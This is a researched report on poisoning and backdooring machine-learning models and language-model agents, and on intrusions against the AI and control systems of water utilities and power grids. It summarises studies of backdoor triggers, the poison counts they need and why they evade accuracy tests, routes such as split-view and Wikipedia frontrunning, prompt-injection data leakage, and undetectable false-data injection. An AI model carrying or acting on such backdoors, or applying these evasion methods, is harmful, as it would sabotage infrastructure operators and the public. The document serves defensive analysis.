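*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first well-known demonstration of a backdoor in a neural network. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model or downloads a trained one. The researchers trained a network to recognise American road signs, but to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it. Across three different stickers, the networks misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The researchers also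 put a sticker on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In one of the three networks, accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The averages obscure this drop, but a customer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed it.

Gu and colleagues then retrained a backdoored American network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones, while a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so some of the backdoor had survived. The researchers had to strengthen the backdoor by hand to lower the score on marked signs to 45.1%, about 25 points below that of the network without the backdoor. This also lowered accuracy on unmarked signs to 68.3%.

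The attacker in this study had complete control of the training and could edit the model's parameters directly. A dishonest supplier could have that much control, but an outsider who can only add or change some of the data would have less.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Large language models, which power chatbots, first learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more documents as training sets grew, until the attack became impractical.

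*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model stays nearly the same as models and their training data grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally trained on more text, as they would in practice. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. These were meant to create a crude backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

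The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. The team measured the backdoor's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the fully trained models.

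A fixed number of poisoned documents is a smaller share of a larger collection. In a collection of ten million documents, 250 are 0.0025%, and in a collection of a billion they are 0.000025%. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the documents would have to plant 10,000 in the first collection and a million in the second. Souly and colleagues measured the share in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

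In the water model example, adding clean text does not contradict the false rule if the unusual code that triggers it never appears in that text. This may be why extra clean text helps so little. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

Poisoned data can also change a model during fine-tuning, the stage at which a utility might adapt a vendor's model. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

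Further clean training weakened the backdoors. The researchers gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, then gradually weakened over at least 1,700 more steps of clean training. How fast it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data, and the researchers could not explain why. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, a backdoor learned at the start had almost disappeared after about 100,000 clean examples.

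Training that corrected the behaviour directly worked much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated the stage in which developers teach a model to behave well, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training cut it to almost nothing in Pythia. This test was easier for the defender than a real case, because the examples taught the exact opposite of what the backdoor did, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to correct. The researchers also state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show a backdoor surviving the realistic training that follows the first stage.

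### Backdoors in AI agents

A year later, in October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues took up that question for AI agents, which are models that act on a computer by issuing commands. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. Each model first copied good examples, then learned to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and finally practised computer tasks with answers that a program could check.

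The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers tried two types of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking type of file location that could occur in the victim's own requests, so the attacker would not have to do anything once the agent was in use. This second trigger worked equally well with locations that had never appeared in the poisoned documents.

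The table gives success rates after all training, averaged over three runs, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, each try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, each try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
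| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figure of roughly 92% in the study's summary is how often the agent issued the harmful command at least once when given the same request 32 times. Hu and colleagues defend this measure because a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker would need only one success. This is reasonable for a criminal who will accept any victim, but the success rate for each try, about 51% at best, is more relevant to a terrorist who wants one particular utility to fail on one particular day.

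Harmful actions did survive the agent training. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-try rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before any agent training it was only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Clean training taught the model that format and so made the backdoor more effective, which means a test before that training would have underestimated the danger.

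The amount of poison matters much more here than it did for gibberish, so the 250 documents that were enough there shouldn't be taken as enough to make an AI agent do something dangerous. At 0.1%, the training data contained roughly half a million poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. With 250 documents, the agents never issued the harmful command in five runs. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued it at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual tries. These smaller tests were single runs. The researchers did not test the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger with any amount between 250 documents and the full half million, so the threshold for a reliable harmful action could be anywhere in that range.

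Hu and colleagues also counted commands in the agents' output rather than damage to real machines. They had another AI model review a sample, and it judged that 98.5% of the commands produced by the ordinary trigger would have worked.

### Dormant backdoors and ordinary accuracy tests

A dormant backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Hershkovitz warns that an attacker could plant one long before it is needed and leave it inactive until a crisis, while defenders remain unsure whether their model contains one. The trigger can be ordinary content rather than a secret word. Some researchers have built backdoors that respond to mentions of events after the model's release, and the file locations used as triggers in the agent study would have come up during normal work.

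Ordinary accuracy tests miss such a backdoor because accuracy is an average over the test examples. Even if the model gets every example containing the trigger wrong, its score falls by no more than the share of examples that contain it. Engineers usually build the test set from records of normal operation, which do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor does not change the score.

The experimental results match this arithmetic. The poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests. Before agent training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After agent training, when the trigger was absent, the poisoned models never issued the harmful command on a standard set of computer tasks and issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on other tasks.

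It is impossible to test every possible trigger. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and a trigger can also be a longer string, a writing style or a combination of circumstances. Some detection methods examine the model's internals instead. Gu and colleagues, for example, found groups of artificial neurons in their road-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present, but they already knew which sticker was the trigger.

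All the working backdoors described here come from laboratories. None of these studies reports a backdoor planted by a terrorist or found in a model running infrastructure.

### Where poisoning fails or remains uncertain

Poisoned data must first reach the training set, and developers filter web text heavily before training on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure how much planted material survives collection, extraction and filtering. If a filter removed 90% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would have to plant 2,500. That would hardly stop an attacker with software to write the documents, and Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison. Filtering is a bigger obstacle when an attack needs more documents, since the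 same filter would raise half a million to five million.

Researchers still dispute whether later training removes a backdoor. It almost completely removed the backdoors in the smaller tests by Souly and colleagues, but not those in the agent study. These results do not contradict each other, because the two teams planted different behaviours, used very different amounts of poisoned data and trained their models differently afterwards. In the agent study, larger models had stronger backdoors, which is worrying because leading commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters. But nobody has published a test at that scale, and many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data that neither study included.

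An attacker who plants data in public sources also cannot test the result. The two-level formulation assumes that the attacker knows the type of model and the rest of the data, but an outsider has to build a substitute model and hope that the real one reacts the same way. Chance also affects the outcome. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the same amount of poison and the ordinary trigger gave 32-try success rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%. Training settings that the attacker cannot see matter too. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adjusting how far each example shifted the parameters changed the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison also depends on the size of the model and how far its training has progressed. It measured performance on clean text rather than the success of a backdoor,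 so its results do not overturn the near-constant count, but they are another reason to doubt that the same count would work for every attack.

Delay is another problem for attackers, especially a group that wants to strike on a chosen date. Somebody has to collect the data, then train, adapt, test and release the model, and a utility has to adopt it. The attacker controls none of these steps and may never learn whether they happened. The agent backdoor had another weakness. The poisoned documents contained a fixed address for the attacker's server, so the server would have to be running and unblocked whenever an agent met the trigger. But the attacker could replace the program at that address at any time, so the plan would not have to be ready when the poisoning began.

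An insider at the water utility may know the model, the tests and the retraining date, which avoids some of these difficulties, and could try out false records on a copy. The results for language models are little help in estimating how many records the insider would need to change. Most research on poisoning concerns models that label images or write text, although the 2018 warfarin study tested attacks on models that predict a number, as a demand forecast does. If the insider wants low forecasts on all hot days, the genuine records of hot days contradict the false ones, so the share of false records matters again.

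The widest gap is between the behaviours researchers have tested and the sabotage of a plant. An operator would notice if a chatbot produced gibberish or suddenly switched to German. Damaging a pumping station would require sending the right command to the right equipment at a moment when it could do harm. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoor produced a fixed command and that they had not shown one that could adapt to the state of the surrounding system. A fixed command could be enough, though, if it downloaded and ran a program that let a waiting attacker into the computer. The danger would then depend on what else that computer can reach.

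## How corrupted data reaches a model

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the false data directly into the training set. A real attacker has to find a way to get it there, and how hard that is depends on who controls the data. Anyone can publish a web page that a chatbot's developer may later collect, but only a few people can edit a water utility's consumption records.

| Route | Who controls it | What an outsider needs | Time before any effect | Infrastructure models that depend on it |
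|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Website owners, then the developers who collect and filter the pages | A website, or a site that accepts comments | Months or longer, until a developer trains a new model and an operator adopts it | Language models in staff assistants and coding tools |
| Shared datasets | The dataset's keepers and the owners of the sites it draws on | Control of a listed web address, or the ability to edit a source such as Wikipedia | Until somebody next downloads the data and trains on it | Image models, for example for inspecting equipment |
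| Model repositories | The hosting company and whoever published the model | An account and a willing user, or a trusted publisher's password | As soon as a user puts the model to work | Any model that a vendor adapts from a downloaded one |
| Data vendors and labelling contractors | The vendor | A job there, or an intrusion | Until the customer next trains a model | General-purpose models, and specialised ones that need human labels |
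| Documents a deployed model looks up | Website owners, or the operator | A web page if the model searches the web, otherwise access to the operator's files | Hours or days | Assistants that answer from manuals or search results |
| The operator's own records | The operator and its contractors | An insider, an intrusion or access to the sensors | Until the next retraining | Demand forecasting and fault detection |

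The last column is based on how engineers commonly build such models, because operators publish little about the ones they use. Insiders have no separate row because a dishonest employee could work for any of these organisations.

### Public web pages

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive whose software visits websites and stores copies of their pages. Developers then extract the text, remove duplicates and filter out pages that look like spam or nonsense. An attacker who owns a website controls what its pages contain but none of the later steps.

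An attacker without a website may still be able to plant text, because many sites let visitors post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often planted comments would reach a training set. The researchers examined 181,857 archived pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of these, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which was enough for a crude backdoor in some experiments.

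The true rate could be higher, because the estimate counts every page without a comment section as a failed attempt, and a real attacker would skip those pages. It could also be lower, because the researchers worked on stored copies and never posted anything, so no moderator or spam filter could delete their comments. They also tested online adverts, which failed because the page text that crawlers save does not include advert text.

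Planted text may have little effect even if it reaches the training set. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed text planted to make a model write gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. The researchers then trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, before fine-tuning them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

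### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, an ideological but non-violent campaign launched publicly in January 2026, aims to damage AI models through the public web. Its organisers supply an endless stream of corrupted text and code, which sympathetic website owners pass to the crawlers that collect training data. According to Futurism, the organisers write on the project's website that machine intelligence is "a threat to the human species" and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One organiser described the project as a weapon and told the technology news site The Register that regulation could not stop a technology that had already spread worldwide.

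Futurism questioned how many website owners would take part and whether AI companies could simply filter out the material. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also points out that companies filter and review their data long before training.

Filtering is a weak protection against poisoned code. In August 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the Poison Fountain service for *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). They checked 322 by hand and found errors such as faulty logic or invented facts in 68% of those. They then ran the collected material through publicly available filters. A code filter accepted 93.6% of the poisoned code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary, unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Three text filters accepted 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the poisoned text. Most of the rejections came from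 a single rule about how many words contain letters, which rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. The filters checked format, and none of them removed text because it was false.

Getting its data collected is a bigger problem for the campaign. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own address. It had no record of the one independent site that Zhang and colleagues checked. AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so they may have collected more. The code filter was designed for files from public code repositories, so the poisoned code would have to be uploaded there first. Another tool already automates such uploads.

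Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has changed a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one on its output. Its errors are also general and have no trigger, and Cinà and colleagues doubted that this kind of poisoning could seriously harm deep networks. But activists' material can get into a real training set. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, and found one page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

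### Documents that a model looks up

A chatbot that searches the web before answering can repeat false claims from a web page without being retrained. The software finds documents that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a corrupted document is a false input, not data poisoning as this report uses the term. Hershkovitz uses the term more broadly, to include corrupting sources that a model consults.

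Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an entirely false web page that ranked technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were repeating its claims, although Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not. Despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page by searching, because developers do not retrain and release a model in a day. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that online groups had once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to say that President Trump had died of rabies.

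An infrastructure operator might use an AI assistant that answers technicians' questions from equipment manuals and safety procedures. If the assistant reads only the operator's files, an outsider would have to alter those files or corrupt a manual at the supplier. If it also searches the web, a false page might be enough, but the attacker would have to guess what a technician will ask and hope that the page ranks above the manufacturer's. Deleting the false document stops the false answers, unless somebody has already copied an answer into a procedure or a training set.

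### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated. Because it is state-aligned, it doesn't show what a terrorist group has done or could easily afford. Researchers disagree about whether it has influenced chatbots through their training or only through web search results.

The network is large, but estimates of its size vary. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes hundreds of sites that have spread such material since 2014 and targeted more than 80 countries and regions. Wikipedia articles have linked to some of them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites and 3.6 million articles in a year, which is nearly 10,000 articles a day. Pulse Z reported that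 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, put the output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and found that it later rose to as many as 23,000.

In March 2025 NewsGuard published a test of 10 leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard warned that the network might be "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with falsehoods so that they end up in training data or search results.

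*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. Almost all the links appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers blame "data voids", topics with so little reliable information that a search returns whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting a chatbot as having repeated a claim when it had flagged the claim as disinformation.

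Data voids are a convincing explanation for the links, but the study could not show what the models had learned in training. It tested chatbots connected to search engines, and a model can repeat an article from its training data without linking to anything. Data voids and grooming can also work together, since a network that publishes thousands of articles a day could fill a void on purpose. The researchers accept that people sometimes create voids artificially.

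DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for evidence that models had been trained on Pravda articles. It found that Common Crawl, a major source of training data, had archived the articles extensively. The researchers also gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the beginnings of texts to complete, and the results suggested that it had learned some of the material. But Meta filters its data before training, and outsiders cannot reconstruct exactly what a model learned from. The model's training data also ended in December 2023, before most of the growth in the Pravda network's output. The articles have probably reached at least one model, but nobody has shown that training on them changed the answers people receive.

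### Shared datasets

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and distributing them can breach copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the dataset's creators compiled the list.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could corrupt a training dataset that lists the web addresses of pictures. A website's owner may stop paying for its domain name, and anyone can then buy the name and put different pictures at the listed addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainers and its later users see different data. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular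 datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. The price is well within the budget of RAND's lowest tier of attacker, which is up to $1,000.

The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of 10 datasets and recorded who requested the missing pictures. They concluded that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. In a simulation on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image as they intended 60% of the time.

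Wikipedia publishes copies of the whole encyclopaedia on a regular schedule, and developers train models on those copies. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but any false edit present at the moment of copying stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the copying process would reach a given article, which would let an attacker edit it shortly beforehand, an attack they called frontrunning. From records of past edits, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. However, the estimate was based on only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could keep trying. Of 35 other language editions,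 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used either method. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only clear match belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets published a cryptographic hash of each picture, a digital fingerprint that changes if the picture changes in any way. A download program can use these fingerprints to reject altered files, and the team added this as an optional check to the most popular program. The check stops split-view poisoning but also rejects harmless changes. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Three datasets released after the study first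 appeared had no fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until trusted editors had time to correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the encyclopaedia, acknowledged the weakness.

A company that inspects power lines with drones might start with a supplier's model trained on a public image dataset. To target that company through the dataset, an attacker would have to know which one the supplier would use and corrupt it before the supplier downloaded it.

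### Model repositories, software packages and data vendors

A model repository is a website where people publish trained models for others to download. Anyone can upload a model, but someone then has to choose it over well-known alternatives. An attacker who takes over a trusted publisher's account avoids that problem. Either way, the attacker can control all of the training, as Gu and colleagues did with their road-sign network, and does not have to get individual documents past a filter. If a vendor builds a fault detector on a downloaded model with a backdoor, every utility that buys the detector may receive the backdoor too.

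The best-documented recent compromise in the AI supply chain involved the software package LiteLLM and the data vendor Mercor. LiteLLM is a free library that helps programs communicate with different AI models. In March 2026 attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, a digest of a TechRepublic article. A personal blog post, *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, traces the attack to the compromise on 19 March of Trivy, another free program, which companies use to check software for security weaknesses.

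One victim of the LiteLLM supply chain attack was Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The stolen material may have included details of how leading companies train their models.

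This was theft, and the reports do not describe anyone altering training data. But an intruder who can copy a vendor's files can also change them if the stolen account has write access. Customers who trusted the vendor would then train models on the false examples. The case also shows that an attacker may need little time, because companies often install updates automatically and a malicious version can spread widely before anyone notices.

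An attacker could control training data more precisely through a labelling contractor than through the public web. Suppose a power company sends a contractor thousands of photographs of insulators, and workers label each insulator as cracked or sound. A worker who deliberately labels cracked insulators as sound teaches the model to miss real faults. But one worker normally sees only part of the collection, and a careful contractor has several people label the same photograph. A supervisor or an intruder who can edit the finished labels is therefore more dangerous.

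### Insiders

An insider's access depends on the job. A meter technician can affect what a sensor reports, a database administrator can change years of archived readings, and the engineer who prepares the training set can decide which records to leave out. Leaving out genuine records can distort a model as much as adding false ones. If the hottest days are missing from the archive, a water forecasting model has no examples of demand in such heat, and an investigator who checks the remaining records for false entries will find none.

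People with an ideological motive may already work close to the training data of general-purpose models. According to Futurism, an unnamed source told The Register that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. The claim comes from that one person, who had an interest in making the project sound important. The group's publicised method also works through ordinary websites and needs no inside access. Still, a developer that screens only for spies and thieves could overlook an employee who wants its models to fail.

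### A utility's own records

A water utility trains its forecasting model mostly on records that never appear on the public web. Meters and sensors send readings to the control-room software, which stores them in an archive. Staff or a contractor then export the readings, fill gaps, remove obvious errors and combine them with weather data before retraining the model. Meter manufacturers, telephone networks and cloud companies may also handle the data, giving more people the chance to change it.

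An attacker could corrupt sensor records by tampering with the sensors, though not by publishing false web pages. Altering one household meter would hardly change a forecast for a district with thousands of meters. A fault detector for a single pump is more exposed because it may learn from only a few sensors. It typically learns what normal operation looks like from past readings, so if false readings enter those records as normal, the retrained model may later ignore a real fault that resembles them.

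The delay between corrupting the data and affecting the model depends on how often the utility retrains, which could be every night or once in several years. Frequent retraining brings false records into the model sooner, but it also gives engineers more chances to replace a bad model. The false records can stay in the archive and affect every later version.

Hospitals are partly exposed to both routes. They hold patient records privately, but researchers often pool records from several institutions to train a model, so a hospital may depend on data that staff elsewhere entered and checked. According to Hershkovitz, the 2018 warfarin study showed that small, targeted changes to medical data can mislead a model that helps set doses.

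There is far more public evidence for the open routes than for the others, and it concerns general-purpose models. Pravda and Poison Fountain target systems that learn from the whole web, and Mercor's best-known customers build such systems. None of these cases involved a utility's private records.

A utility weakens the separation between public and private data when it adds a general-purpose model to its control room, for example to summarise alarms or write code that processes sensor data. Poisoned data from the public web could then affect the advice operators receive, or a program that handles their records, even if the forecasting model learned only from genuine readings. The potential harm depends on what the utility lets the general-purpose model read and change. An outsider without an accomplice will usually have to start with an intrusion to corrupt the forecasting model.

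## Intrusion into deployed systems

An intruder in a water utility's network may be able to reach the trained model, the live readings, any AI agents and the controllers, as well as the archive of consumption records. What the operator would notice depends on which of these the intruder alters.

### What an intruder could change

Anyone who can write to the server that holds the model can replace the model file or edit its parameters. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, note that attackers can use such edits to make a model behave as they want. The operator would see forecasts that arrive on time and look plausible but are wrong. Unlike poisoning, this makes the file differ from the approved version, so comparing its cryptographic hash with one stored out of the intruder's reach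 would reveal the change.

That check doesn't help if the engineers themselves change the file. To run a model on a small device at a pumping station, they often compress it, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which the full model passed its tests, but compressing it triggered hidden harmful behaviour. A utility that compresses a model would have to test the compressed version as well as the original.

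Attackers can also get into a system through a model file. Some file formats let a program run as soon as someone opens the file. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public model repository, and similar ones were still being found a year later. Such a model might forecast demand well while the hidden program gave an attacker access to the server, so the operator would have no reason to suspect it.

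If an intruder edited the retraining records, the operator would see errors only after the next retraining, and only in the conditions that the false records describe. Comparing the archive with old printed reports or customers' bills might reveal the changes, but someone would have to think to do it.

If the intruder alters live sensor readings before they reach the model, operators see believable values on their screens and a forecast that agrees with them. The discrepancy shows up outside the control room, when customers complain of weak pressure or a technician at the tank finds a different level from the one on screen.

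An AI agent also depends on written instructions and an account with certain permissions. An intruder could change the instructions so that the agent dismisses a type of alarm, or give an agent that is only supposed to read data the right to change setpoints. The agent's actions would then appear in the logs under its own account and look authorised. Smith and Ingram warn that an agent with too much autonomy can turn a malicious request into a breach, because an agent connected to a database can alter it and one with command-line access can run programs. An attacker does not always need to change the instructions, and Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant through which documents supplied to guide the model could cause it to leak data.

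Some intruders may want only to make the AI useless. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who slow a system down or flood it with false alarms. Operators might mistake this for an overloaded server or a badly tuned detector and switch the system off.

Finally, an intruder who reaches the controllers can bypass the AI. Staff may find that a password no longer works or that a pump has vanished from the display. Or the display may look normal because the intruder has falsified it. The forecasting model could go on predicting demand correctly while nobody is able to act on its predictions.

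### False inputs and the power grid

Researchers have studied false inputs most thoroughly in power grids, where control rooms use a program called a state estimator. Because meters are imperfect and don't cover the whole network, the estimator calculates the network condition that best fits all the readings. It uses conventional statistics rather than machine learning, but any error in its results would carry over to an AI model that relies on them.

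Suppose one power line feeds two others. A meter on the incoming line reads 100 megawatts (MW), and meters on the outgoing lines read 60 and 40, which add up to 100. If an attacker changes the 60 to 80, the outgoing readings total 120 MW, 20 more than the incoming reading. The estimator calculates the balanced flows with the smallest total squared error, which are 106.7 MW in and 73.3 and 33.3 MW out. Every reading is then 6.7 MW away from its estimate. If the meters are normally accurate to within 1 MW, that difference is large enough to trigger an alarm. Three meters aren't enough to identify which reading is wrong, but the control room operators know not to trust the estimate.

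If the attacker also changes the incoming reading from 100 to 120, the numbers add up again, the errors disappear, and the estimator accepts a flow that doesn't exist.

The same thing can happen in a network of any size. If z is the list of readings and x is the unknown state of the network, then z = Hx + e, where H is a table of numbers determined by the network's layout and electrical properties, and e is ordinary meter error. The estimator chooses the state x̂ that minimizes the squared size of z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the remaining error is above a limit. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is some false change in the state, the estimator chooses x̂ + c instead. The remaining error is then z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals z − Hx̂, so the alarm is no more likely to sound than with unaltered readings.

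Liu, Ning and Reiter published this result in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) and demonstrated it in simulations on standard test networks. Engineers had designed the checks to catch faulty meters, which rarely go wrong in a coordinated way. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the network's configuration and can alter a suitable set of readings, both of which are hard to achieve. In a real grid, the incoming line probably has a meter at its far end, which still reads 100. The attacker would have to change that reading too, and perhaps others beyond it, until no genuine reading contradicted the false ones.

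Later work refined these requirements. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) showed that defenders need to protect only a well-chosen set of basic measurements, not every meter. In the example above, two trustworthy meters are enough, because the third can't then change without causing a mismatch. *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation With Respect to False Data Injection Cyber-Attacks* (Hug and Giampapa, 2012) replaced the simplified linear equations with the fuller ones for alternating current, and found that these equations and some features of a grid's layout give it some natural protection. However, *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2015) showed that an attacker might not need the network's parameters in advance, and could learn enough from the readings. That attacker would still have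 to collect readings before altering any.

An outsider who tampers with one meter is unlikely to fool a grid's estimator. Someone inside the control centre, where all the readings arrive, would have a much better chance. A water utility's forecasting model is easier to mislead if it takes its temperature data from a single feed, because there is no second reading to check it against.

### The July 2026 attacks on American water systems

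The intruders who disrupted American water supplies in 2026 used a much simpler approach. On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency publicly warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The intruders had reached controllers connected to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. Staff could no longer monitor the connected equipment, and in some cases it stopped working.

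Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. A loss of pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. The severity depended partly on whether the affected controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. At least one organisation found that the programs on its controllers differed from the originals at several sites. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers use the same method against several customers.

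In a bulletin on the same day, CISA (2026) described boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation at utilities of all sizes. Even a well-run utility could have an exposed controller without knowing it, because operators, vendors and contractors had installed mobile-network modems that nobody had recorded.

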